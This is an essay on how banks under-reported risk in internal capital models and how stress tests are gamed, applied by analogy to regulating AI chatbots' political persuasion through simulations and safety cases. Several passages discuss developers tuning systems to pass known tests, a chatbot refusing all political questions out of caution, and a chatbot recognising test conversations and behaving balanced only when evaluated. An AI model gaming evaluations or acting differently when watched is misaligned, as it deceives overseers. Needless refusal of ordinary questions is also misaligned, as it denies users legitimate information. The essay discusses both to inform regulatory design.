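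Regulators began letting banks use internal models for trading risk in the late 1990s, and Basel II, which German banks adopted in 2007, extended this to loans. Supervisors wanted capital to follow risk more closely, and banks had far more information about their borrowers than any supervisor could collect. Basel II also encouraged banks to invest in better risk management by setting slightly lower capital requirements, on average, for those that used internal models.

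A bank with permission estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year (PD), and the rules converted it into capital:

`capital per €1 lent = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × adjustments`

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. G and N convert probabilities into positions on a bell curve and back. The figure 0.999 stands for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because banks should cover ordinary losses in other ways. The adjustments depend mainly on the length of the loan. In the simpler version, banks estimated only PD and regulators supplied the rest. In the advanced version, banks also estimated LGD and the amount a borrower would owe at default.

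With the regulators' standard values, a bank must hold €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending if it estimates the borrower's probability of default at 0.38 percent, and €6.09 if it estimates 0.54 percent. Required capital rises fastest with the probability of default for the safest borrowers, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off a low estimate reduces required capital more than taking it off a high one.

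Banks needed supervisors' approval before they could use these estimates to set their capital. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used the internal model in its own business for at least three years and that the model measured credit risk well. Supervisors then examined the model. After approval, the bank had to move the whole portfolio of loans to the new approach permanently and validate the model every year.

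### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

Supervisors could not examine every portfolio at once, so a bank might have approval to use its own models for one portfolio while still waiting for approval for another. It estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only in the approved portfolio. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this delay as a natural experiment. Its data were central bank records of large corporate loans from 2008 to 2012, including loans made by the 45 German banks that had applied to use internal models.

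The banks' estimates of default rates were too low in all five years for approved loans. For loans still waiting for approval, the estimates matched the actual default rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterward. Even for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set capital.

The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital:

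| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, from estimates | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as many | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

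The financial crisis does not seem to explain the gap. Estimates based on good years will be too low in a bad one, so the crisis could have produced a gap innocently, but it also hit the loans that were waiting for approval, and the gap persisted through the recovery. Worse methods do not seem to explain it either, since the banks' methods for approved loans were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default.

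A "winner's curse" is harder to rule out. Even if several banks estimate a company's risk honestly, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks may end up making the loans whose risk they have underestimated. The timing partly fits this explanation, because estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach, while loans made in the year after the reform had a larger bias than loans made in the year before.

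Behn and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because banks charged higher interest on the approved loans, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that really thought a borrower was unusually safe would presumably have charged less. But they had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so their evidence that capital was too low is stronger than their evidence that banks knew it.

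A winner's curse could affect an honest AI developer too. Suppose it simulates many AI systems whose true effect is to shift opinion by 5.5 points, and the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. About three in ten systems will score below the 5-point limit, with an average score of 4.4. If the developer releases only those systems, all of them will actually exceed the limit.

### Different banks, the same loan

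Several banks often share one large loan, which makes it easy to compare their assessments of the same borrower. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the default probabilities that 15 large US banks reported for nearly 15,000 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate with the median of the reported estimates.

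One bank's risk estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Each percentage point less in a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with low and high capital could differ by as much as a full percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by about a third.

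Plosser and Santos found that the link between capital and estimates remained when they looked at changes within each bank. The link therefore does not seem to arise just because bolder banks both hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. They also considered whether banks with little capital joined only the loans they thought safe. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves and so had other reasons to take part. Poor skill is unlikely to explain errors that go in the same direction whenever capital is short, because it would produce scattered errors.

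The link was also stronger for private companies, since there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. Banks with less capital reported default probabilities that explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set interest rates using information they left out of the reported probabilities.

The study has a weak benchmark, though. On average, only 2.4 banks reported estimates for each loan, and the median of two estimates is just the point halfway between them. The study also measures disagreement, so it cannot show whether the low or high estimates were closer to the truth. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital.

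### Trading losses after capital falls

Trading risk allows a more direct test, because losses should exceed an accurate 99 percent daily value at risk on about 0.63 days per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected data on these days, called exceptions, for 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013.

Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter in the calm years before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterward. The low overall average of 0.54 obscures the increase in the middle period. When a bank's ratio of shareholder funds to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Greater risk-taking alone would not explain this, since a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk.

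Begley and colleagues adjusted for each bank's usual record and for market conditions in each quarter, which addresses the simplest innocent explanations. But being unprepared for the crisis might have led a bank both to lose capital and to underestimate its risk. To test this, they used the Basel zones. A bank that moves from four exceptions in a year to five enters the yellow zone and comes under much of the closer scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

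This is suggestive, but exceptions tend to cluster, so a bank with five recent ones would probably have more anyway. Banks' reported risk responded less to recent market swings when their capital was low, which is perhaps stronger evidence. It suggests that one way banks kept the figure down was through their choice of volatility estimates.

These researchers could not read the banks' emails, as the London Whale investigators could, so they inferred motives from figures. The three studies have different weaknesses, but all of them link low estimates of risk to the banks or loans that stood to gain most. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not alleging fraud. Thousands of small modeling choices can add up to a large bias without anyone entering a false number.

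### Identical portfolios

Bank supervisors ran a simpler check by giving many banks the same imaginary trading portfolios. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions calculated the risk of these portfolios. On the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was 24 to 30 percent of the average. Banks disagreed more about some single positions and complex products.

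The Committee then recalculated value at risk using the same length of data, method of scaling up to ten days and percentile calculation. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in how the banks calculated the profits and losses that the portfolios would have made in the past. Much of the disagreement therefore came from details that a short list of approved methods would not cover.

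In a similar exercise for loans, 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). Their estimates of how risky those borrowers were differed enough that, for some outliers, a capital ratio of 10 percent could move up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, though most banks were closer together. Across the industry, most of the variation in risk weights came from differences in what banks owned, as the rules intended.

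These exercises had no right answer to compare results against, so they could identify a bank whose estimates were unusual but not a bias shared by the whole industry. The banks that agreed to take part also knew that supervisors were watching. Some disagreement between banks is useful, because banks that all used the same method would share its mistakes.

### How supervisors responded

Some supervisors inspected internal models much more closely. The European Central Bank examined those of 65 banks between 2016 and 2021 and reported that its corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. Requiring approval for models can therefore be quite effective when supervisors recheck them, although that review took about 200 investigations.

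The Basel Committee also restricted banks' use of their own models, in reforms completed in 2017 and revised for trading risk in 2019. It abolished internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and breakdowns. For loans to large companies and other banks, it withdrew the advanced version, in which banks also estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. For trading risk, it now wants supervisors to approve the use of models separately for each trading desk.

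Banks' inputs must now also meet minimums. For example, the default probability they enter for a company must be at least 0.05 percent. That minimum would have done little to correct the worst bias in Germany. In the safest group, the banks' average estimate was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted.

The broadest restriction is the **output floor**. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once using its internal models and once using only the standard weights. The total used to set its capital requirement must be at least 72.5 percent of the standard total. If the standard total is €100 billion and the bank's own is €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

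The floor limits the damage from very low estimates but still allows moderately low ones. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0 percent on loans under approved models and 61.6 percent on loans still under standard weights, so the average under the models was about 80 percent of the standard one. A floor of 72.5 percent might never have taken effect there, despite the serious underestimates, although the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans.

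The floor also brings back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. Once a bank is at the floor, making a safe loan instead of a risky one with the same standard weight no longer reduces its capital requirement.

### The rules in 2026

The Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* comparison of the European, British and American rules describes a fragmented result:

| | Loans | Trading | Output floor |
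|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Internal models allowed, with new limits since 2025 | New rules postponed to at least January 2027 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| UK | Internal models allowed; new limits due in January 2027 | New rules for internal models due in January 2028 | Due in January 2027 at 60%, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| US (proposed) | Standard calculation only | Internal models allowed if supervisors approve | None |

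The largest US banks currently calculate their requirements both ways and must meet the stricter result, which works like a floor of 100 percent. The March 2026 proposals would replace this with a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that each trading desk's internal model would have to be robust enough for supervisors to approve.

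Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, objected that the proposal rejects the output floor and even makes the standard calculation a ceiling for trading risk. A bank would then hold the lower of the standard figure and its internal model's figure for that risk. If the standard calculation gives $100 million, a bank whose model gives $60 million would hold $60 million, and a bank whose model gives $130 million would hold $100 million. According to Barr, the proposals and the planned stress test changes would together cut the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8 percent.

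The missing floor matters less than it would in Europe, because American banks could no longer use internal models for loans. If trading made up a tenth of a bank's standard total, a bank that reported no trading risk would still have an overall figure of at least 90 percent of that total. Limiting the bank's own estimates of trading risk would require a separate floor.

These rules are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to approve them that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

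### Why approval did not suffice

German supervisors examined the internal models before approving them, and the models did well on the usual tests. But the supervisors approved only the method, which the banks then applied to thousands of new borrowers. Some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of judgment, and an examiner can't easily enforce a rule against a loan officer leaving out a bad impression.

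The bias was also hard for supervisors to detect. They examined one internal model at a time, and with few defaults in each portfolio, they could not easily tell bad luck from a bad estimate. Behn and colleagues could pool the loans of 45 banks over five years. They also had the loans' interest rates, which supervisors did not normally see and which gave a second indication of how risky the bank considered each loan.

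An AI regulator that approved a simulation once would face similar problems with every new version of the product. It would need results from several developers and from real use after release. It could also look for other evidence to check developers' results against. For example, if a developer sells advertising in its chatbot, its claims to advertisers about changing people's minds should be roughly consistent with its claims to the regulator, although choosing a product and choosing how to vote are different decisions.

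### A common test population

A public body could adapt the identical-portfolio exercise by giving every developer the same description of a population and the same reference chatbot, with a known bias and a fixed share of attention. Each developer would run its own simulation and submit the simulated shift in opinion.

Suppose the reference chatbot always argues for one side and gets 10 percent of everyone's attention in an evenly split population. Four developers assume a susceptibility of 0.50 and report that the chatbot shifts opinion by 4.5 points, while a fifth assumes 0.38 and reports 2.9 points. The fifth has told the public body that its own product, which gets 16 percent of people's attention, would shift opinion by 4.5 points. With the other developers' susceptibility, that product would shift opinion by 6.9 points, which exceeds the limit. Without the common test, the fifth developer's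 4.5 points would have looked like everyone else's.

The fifth developer might be right and the other four wrong. Unlike the Basel Committee, the public body could sometimes find out, by running a randomized trial of the reference chatbot and keeping the results secret until all the developers had submitted theirs. Like other trials, this one would cover only the direct effect.

A greater danger is that developers would simulate the test population carefully but make their own products look better than they are. German banks' estimates were accurate on loans where those estimates didn't affect how much capital the bank had to hold. The public body would need the developer's code and settings, and it should run the developer's real product through the same simulation. It would also have to change the topics regularly and keep them secret. Finally, it would need legal power to make every large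 developer take part, because the comparison would be much less useful if only confident developers volunteered.

Developers might also copy one another. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. A developer that found a shift of 8 points might look for reasons to bring it closer to 4.5. To discourage this, the public body should score developers against the trials where it has them and treat distance from the median only as a reason to ask questions.

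### A floor under the safeguards

For AI, a floor would limit how far a favorable simulation could loosen the precautions a developer must take. It requires a standard calculation that the developer does not control and a safeguard that can be adjusted by degrees, such as a cap on the AI system's share of attention.

A regulator might prescribe a cautious susceptibility of 0.7. With that value, the formula gives a shift of 5 points or less on an evenly split topic only if the AI system gets no more than 4.8 percent of people's attention. The developer's own figure of 0.5 would allow 11 percent. Under a floor modeled on Basel's, the developer's simulation could raise the permitted share to at most 4.8 ÷ 0.725, or 6.6 percent.

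If the regulator's susceptibility figure is right, the floor reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. At a share of 6.6 percent, opinion shifts by 6.6 points, which is over the limit but well below the 10 points that would follow from a share of 11 percent. If the developer's figure is right, the developer has given up about two fifths of the usage it could safely have had, which is a large loss. It would also have little reason to improve its simulation once it had reached the floor.

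The standard calculation would be the difficult part to adapt for chatbots. Basel's standard weights are crude, but regulators could draw on long experience of loans going bad. Chatbots have no such record, so a susceptibility of 0.7 would be a legally binding guess until trials provided a better figure.

The regulator would also have to measure independently how much attention people pay to the developer's AI system. The Basel Committee found that for one complex type of trading portfolio, the supposedly standard charge used as a floor varied even more between banks than the results of their internal models, because the banks had calculated the charge with other internal models. If the developer supplied the attention estimate itself, it could lower the floor along with the result.

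## Whether to publish the test models and scenarios

A public body that keeps its test topics secret asks AI developers to accept a verdict they cannot check. Large American banks were in a similar position for more than a decade. The Federal Reserve told them the scenario and described its models in general terms, but it did not publish the full equations it used to project losses on their loans. The banks' trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over this in December 2024.

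### From the lawsuit to the final rules

The Fed had already begun in 2019 to describe its quantitative models more fully and to list the variables that mattered most. But from 2020 the test results directly affected each bank's capital requirement. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds anyone. The associations argued that the models and scenarios should go through the same process because they now determined a binding requirement.

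The Fed expected the lawsuit, and on 23 December 2024 it promised to seek comment on its quantitative models and scenarios. The associations sued the next day anyway. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, had called for more transparency that September, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman shares outline for improving bank stress tests* (2024). She became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and took charge of the reform.

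The proposal came out in October 2025. According to a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, the Fed would disclose its models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives it had considered. The documents covered all 21 models that together produce a bank's result.

In February 2026 the Board froze banks' buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this left the buffers at "outdated levels" and said the stagnation he had warned about was already happening. ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of 'gutting' stress tests* (2026) reported that in April the senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees accused the Fed of dismantling the test.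 The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September, with Barr casting the only vote against.

### What the rules require

The Fed must now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its quantitative models. The proposal defined a change as material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the ratios of all tested banks by an average of at least 0.1 points. The Fed could make smaller changes without first inviting comment, but it would have to disclose them.

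The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* describes another change. Each year, the Fed will apply two market shocks to banks with large trading operations and count the one that causes the larger loss, so a bank can no longer do well by preparing for only one shock. Suppose one shock is a jump in interest rates and the other is a collapse. If a bank's trading positions would gain $2 billion from the jump and lose $3 billion from the collapse, the test counts the $3 billion loss.

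The proposed schedule also offers some protection against gaming. The Fed would test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 30 September and publish the draft scenarios around 15 October, too late for a bank to rearrange its loans to suit them. But the formulas mostly stay the same from year to year, so a bank that studies them can adjust its lending before the next test.

### The case for disclosure

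Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argues that the test was unfair because it could raise a bank's capital requirement sharply from one year to the next, and the bank could not see exactly why and had no meaningful way to appeal. Bowman also expects outside criticism to make the quantitative models more reliable. In their response to the final rules, which 鲍 quotes, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association similarly said that public participation improves accuracy and lets banks plan their capital more carefully.

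Morgan Stanley's challenge in 2025 led the Fed to change two of its quantitative models, which is some evidence that criticism from banks can improve the test. Disclosure could also benefit investors, who could work out how a bank's new line of business would affect its capital requirement.

The two sides disagree about the effects of uncertainty over capital requirements. A bank that cannot predict its next requirement usually keeps some capital above the current one, in case the requirement rises. Aiken and colleagues expect that banks able to plan better could lend more. Barr expects that these banks would hold less spare capital, which he considers a drawback because that capital would also absorb losses in a crisis.

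### The case against

Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. His best example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term options that would pay out in a deep recession. The options were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would have protected banks poorly, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices as a real recession set in. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

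This example supports secrecy less than it first appears to. The banks succeeded without the Fed's full equations because they could safely guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession. But publishing the equations lets a bank search them for loans whose losses the Fed underestimates. If many banks find the same loans, they will all be exposed to the same mistake.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also warns of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object only to what raises their requirements, so even a Fed that considers each comment fairly will gradually weaken the test. The record so far is mixed. Both changes that the Fed made to the 2026 scenarios after public comment made the market shock milder, and Morgan Stanley's challenge lowered the bank's buffer. But the second market shock makes the test harsher, because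 the test uses the larger of the two losses.

Barr's third worry is that the tests will stagnate, because the Fed now has to collect and answer comments before making each material change. But the Fed didn't always change the tests when it was freer to do so. Its 2023 scenario, published a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, again assumed falling interest rates.

The two sides also gave very different accounts of what the October 2025 proposal would do to capital. Barr said that changes to three groups of quantitative models would make banks' projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher, which is worth about $115 billion. The staff said that requirements would not change materially. Their own estimates, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 tests, explain how both could be right:

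| Part of the calculation | Effect on the projected fall in banks' capital ratio |
|---|---|
| Existing quantitative models | 2.1 points |
| Loan losses | −0.4 |
| Securities | +0.1 |
| Trading losses | −0.2 |
| Fraud, lawsuits and other operational losses | −0.5 |
| Income before loan losses | +0.7 |
| Proposed quantitative models | 1.8 points |

Barr counted the loan, trading and operational changes, which make the test milder by about a point. The staff also counted the new income calculation, which offsets most of that. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the calculation relies on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks will have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. He may be right about the calculation, since the Fed asked for comments on improving part of it on the day it adopted the final rules.

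Disclosure is also hard to undo. If the Fed later decides that publishing its equations was a mistake, it can withhold new ones, but banks will still have the old ones.

### Barr's alternative

Barr would have the Fed stop using stress test results to set capital requirements. Most large banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and those with a lot of trading would need more under a separate rule. The Fed could then run several scenarios a year, change them freely and keep its equations confidential. The legal case for publishing the equations would disappear, because the results would no longer determine a binding requirement. In exceptional cases, the Fed could still order a particular bank to hold more capital.

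Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, takes a similar view. He thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements and should instead serve as a flexible way to find weaknesses and get banks to fix them.

The German evidence on internal models partly supports this idea, because banks' risk estimates were accurate where they did not affect capital. But Barr acknowledges that under it, two banks with very different risks could end up with the same buffer, and a bank that made itself safer would not get a smaller one.

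### What theory predicts

The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyzed this choice in a 2023 paper on model secrecy. Disclosure lets banks game the test, but secrecy leads them to avoid some useful lending. Suppose a bank knows that a new kind of loan would lose 9 percent of its value in a severe recession, while the supervisor's formula predicts a 3 percent loss. If the supervisor publishes the formula, the bank has a reason to make as many of these loans as it can. If the formula is secret, the bank can't exploit the error, but another bank whose loans would lose only 3 percent may decide not to make them, in case the formula predicts 9 percent.

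Leitner and Williams show that a supervisor can solve the second problem by keeping the formula secret and making the test easier to pass. Some disclosure may still be better, for example if a bank's capital shortfall would not harm society too much. The right amount of disclosure therefore depends on how much harm would result from passing a bank that should have failed.

*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), a theoretical paper about auditors that also discusses the Fed, argues that a company able to choose which transaction its auditor reviews will prefer one that is easy to game. A disclosure policy that works well for a given transaction may therefore lead the company to pick a different one. An AI developer that chooses which topics to simulate could similarly pick ones that are easy to game.

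The theory applies fairly easily to chatbots. A developer that knows the test can tune its AI system to pass. Without that knowledge, it may make the system refuse every political question to be safe, and many people would then lose a useful source of information about taxes or housing policy. The public body could reduce that loss by setting a more generous limit, but that is hard to defend if wrongly passing a system could change the result of a referendum.

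### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had already tried a published stress test that set capital requirements, and it failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee securities backed by them. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and required it to design a stress test.

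The law specified much of the test. Each company had to have enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a large move in interest rates, plus another 30 percent to cover management and operational failures. The losses had to match the worst that any sizable region had experienced. The regulator based them on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where falling oil prices had hurt the economy. The regulator did not finish the rule until 2001, and it published the equations and coefficients with it.

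At the end of 2007, Fannie Mae had about twice as much capital as the test required, and Freddie Mac had nearly three times its own requirement. On 6 September 2008 the government took control of both companies to prevent their collapse, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the failure in a 2015 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They focused on the part of the test that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two serious faults. The regulator never updated the equations or their coefficients while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending changed a great deal. The house-price scenario was also far too mild. Either fault would have led the test to underestimate losses substantially.

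Barr rightly cites this paper as a warning about stagnation, but it is weaker evidence about gaming. Companies with two or three times the required capital had little need to manipulate the test, and a separate legal minimum constrained them more in practice. It also isn't clear that publication caused the stagnation, since Congress had written much of the test into law and the regulator could have updated its coefficients but did not.

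The case also raises a problem for supporters of disclosure. Anyone could read the equations for seven years before the companies failed, but public scrutiny did not get the equations fixed. The Fed's new rules improve on this by requiring a new round of public comment on the scenarios every year. But comments matter only if the Fed acts on them, and people who benefit from a weak test are unlikely to send any.

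### Who would be keeping the secret

In banking, secrecy keeps the details of the test from the banks that have to pass it. The developer in the running example designed its own simulation, so the only company with a reason to game the test already knows the details. If the developer refuses to publish them for fear of gaming, it is withholding them from its critics.

If the developer published only its result of 4.5 points, without the formula and assumptions behind it, no outside critic could discover how fragile that result is.

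The developer might have one legitimate reason to keep part of a simulation confidential. Simulated voters that accurately predicted how real people respond to arguments would also help a political campaign find its most persuasive message. That could justify withholding the simulated voters' detailed profiles and settings, but not the assumed share of attention, the list of topics or the number of discarded runs.

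Keeping the test topics secret is more useful if a public body runs the test, because the developer then cannot train its AI system to be balanced only on those topics. A developer that knew the topics and had a copy of the simulated voters could train the system until the simulated voters stopped changing their minds. The system might then have learned to avoid only the arguments that work on language models, and still be just as persuasive to people.

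### Middle courses

The public body does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Three compromises have different strengths:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can criticize | What a developer can exploit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, secret choice of topics | The formula, the assumptions and the list of possible topics | Errors in the method that affect every topic | Someone independent must choose the topics |
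| Confidential access for reviewers | Only what the reviewers report | Little, unless details leak | Everyone else must trust the reviewers |
| New topics every year, announced in advance | Everything | That year's topics | Results are hard to compare between years |

Publishing the method but keeping the choice of topics secret looks the most promising. The public body could publish a list of 200 topics and draw ten at random for each test. If the AI system leans to one side on 40 of the 200, a draw of ten has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those 40, and a draw of 20 has about a 99 percent chance. The developer could be sure of passing only by making its system balanced on the whole list, which is what the public body wants. The test would still miss new controversies until someone added them to the list.

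The public body should also take a copy of the AI system before it draws the topics, just as the Fed would fix the date of the balance sheet before publishing the scenario. But a developer can update a chatbot overnight, so a pass should apply only to the version tested, and a substantial update should require a new draw. After a test, the public body could publish the topics and results so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

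**Confidential access** has a precedent at the Fed, which set up a council of outside academics in 2012 to advise it on checking its stress test models. The council could examine material the Fed did not publish, but the banks still sued. Reviewers who work in private can find errors, but they can't do much to convince a company that has failed a test it isn't allowed to see. They would be most useful for the parts that must stay secret, such as the detailed profiles of the simulated voters.

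**Changing the scenario every year** helps only if the changes are hard to predict. The Fed wrote a new scenario each year, but the banks that bought recession options still correctly guessed what kind of disaster it would contain. Frequent changes also make progress hard to measure. If the simulated shift falls from 4.5 points to 3.9, the AI system may have improved, or the new topics may be harder to persuade people on. To tell the difference, the public body could keep a few topics the same each year without revealing which.

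Even if the test models and scenarios stay secret, an AI system may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Bank supervisors do not have this problem, because a mortgage performs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A chatbot might therefore give balanced answers to simulated users while arguing for one side with real ones, even if its developer never intended this. To check, the public body would need to compare the system's answers in the simulation with a sample of its answers to real users on the same topics. It could get that sample only from the developer or from users who agreed to share their conversations.

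## What simulation results could support in an AI safety case

Even after a public body has run a developer's real product through a simulation, someone must still decide what the resulting figure proves, which depends on the claim it has to support.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the argument explains why the evidence makes the claim believable. Safety cases for AI sometimes leave out this argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, point to a published example that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument.

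In the running example, the evidence is that simulated opinion moved by 4.5 points, and the claim is that real opinion will move by less than 5. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call this substitution, where the developer replaces a claim it cannot test with a related one that it can. They warn that a safety case built this way no longer faithfully shows how a failure would happen. The developer therefore has to argue that its simulated people are a good guide to real ones.

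### The developer's safety case, step by step

The scope of the developer's safety case is the August 2026 version of its chatbot, open to the whole public of one country for a year. The objective is that the chatbot will not move average opinion on any contested policy by 5 points or more. The argument has seven steps:

| Step | Support so far | Support still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A shift of less than 5 points is acceptable | The developer's own choice | A decision by someone else that also considers close votes |
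| 2. The chatbot's bias is no worse than in the simulation | The simulated chatbot always argues for one side | A check that a subtler bias does not persuade people more |
| 3. It gets no more than 10% of people's attention | An assumption | Usage data, and a cap in case usage grows |
| 4. People's susceptibility is no higher than 0.5 | An assumption | Trials that measure it separately from attention |
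| 5. Opinions spread between people as the formula describes | Experiments on small groups without chatbots | Surveys of people who know the users |
| 6. The result holds for other topics | A simulation of one evenly split topic | Trials on several topics |
| 7. Other companies' chatbots do not add to the shift | None | Data on competitors' usage and bias |

Step 2 has the best support. The developer's own formula gives a shift of 6.4 points on a topic where average opinion starts at 0.30, which contradicts step 6. An honest developer would have to limit its claim to evenly split topics, but it would have difficulty keeping the chatbot from discussing others.

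The argument needs all seven steps. If the developer is 90 percent sure of each and the steps are independent, it can be only 48 percent sure of all seven. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, it would have to be 99.3 percent sure of each step. Touzet and colleagues caution that independence is often a doubtful assumption in such calculations. The chance that the chatbot stays under the limit may also be higher than the developer's confidence in the argument, because the chatbot could stay under it even if a step is false. For example, people might give the chatbot more attention than the developer assumed but be harder to persuade.

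Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case. The developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in the AI system after release and must write a new safety case if it improves by more than that. A developer worried about influence could add a similar condition for usage.

The simulation might still support more modest claims than the one in this safety case.

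### Revealing a way harm could spread

The weakest useful claim a simulation can support is that a harm could happen in a particular way. Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulation of AI-edited posts supports such a claim by showing how a small editing bias could grow as it passed through a network.

A simulation can support this claim without accurate numbers if other researchers can repeat the result, the effect disappears when they remove the AI system, and each step leading to the effect is plausible for real people. The developer can then enter the finding in a hazard log, the list safety engineers keep of dangers they still have to deal with. If the finding is a false alarm, the developer loses some time investigating it.

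A simulation that reveals no danger is much weaker evidence. The AI Security Institute notes that a search that finds no problems counts in a safety case only if there is good reason to trust it, such as searchers who were capable and had an incentive to find problems. A simulation also cannot reveal anything its builders left out. In the opinion formula, people never stop talking to one another, so no run can show a chatbot replacing conversations between friends.

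### Ranking two safeguards

A somewhat stronger claim is that one safeguard works better than another. For example, the developer could cap usage so that the chatbot's share of attention falls from 10 to 4.5 percent, or it could train the chatbot to argue for a position of 0.75 instead of 1, which halves its distance from an evenly split public. The formula gives these shifts:

| Susceptibility | No safeguard | Usage cap | More balanced chatbot |
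|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 23.7 points | 14.4 points | 11.8 points |

Both safeguards help in both rows, so the developer can claim that either is better than none. But which one is better depends on how susceptible people are. When people hold only weakly to their first opinions, even a chatbot that gets little attention eventually pulls them toward its position, so that position matters more.

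A ranking should therefore stay the same under every plausible set of assumptions, and the simulation should have ranked other pairs correctly in trials with people. Ten correct rankings out of ten could be fairly convincing, since random guessing would achieve that about once in a thousand attempts. The trials should include some close pairs, because almost any simulation would correctly rank a mild chatbot against an aggressive one.

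### Working out what follows from stated assumptions

A safety case that mentions a limit needs the size of an effect as well as a ranking. A simulation can estimate that size under stated conditions, as a stress test does for a bank. With the opinion formula, the developer can prove such a claim with algebra alone. The shift always grows when susceptibility or attention grows, so the developer only has to calculate it for the highest values of both. At a susceptibility of 0.7 and an attention share of 4.8 percent, the shift on an evenly split topic is 5 points. If the formula is right, no combination of lower values can produce a larger shift.

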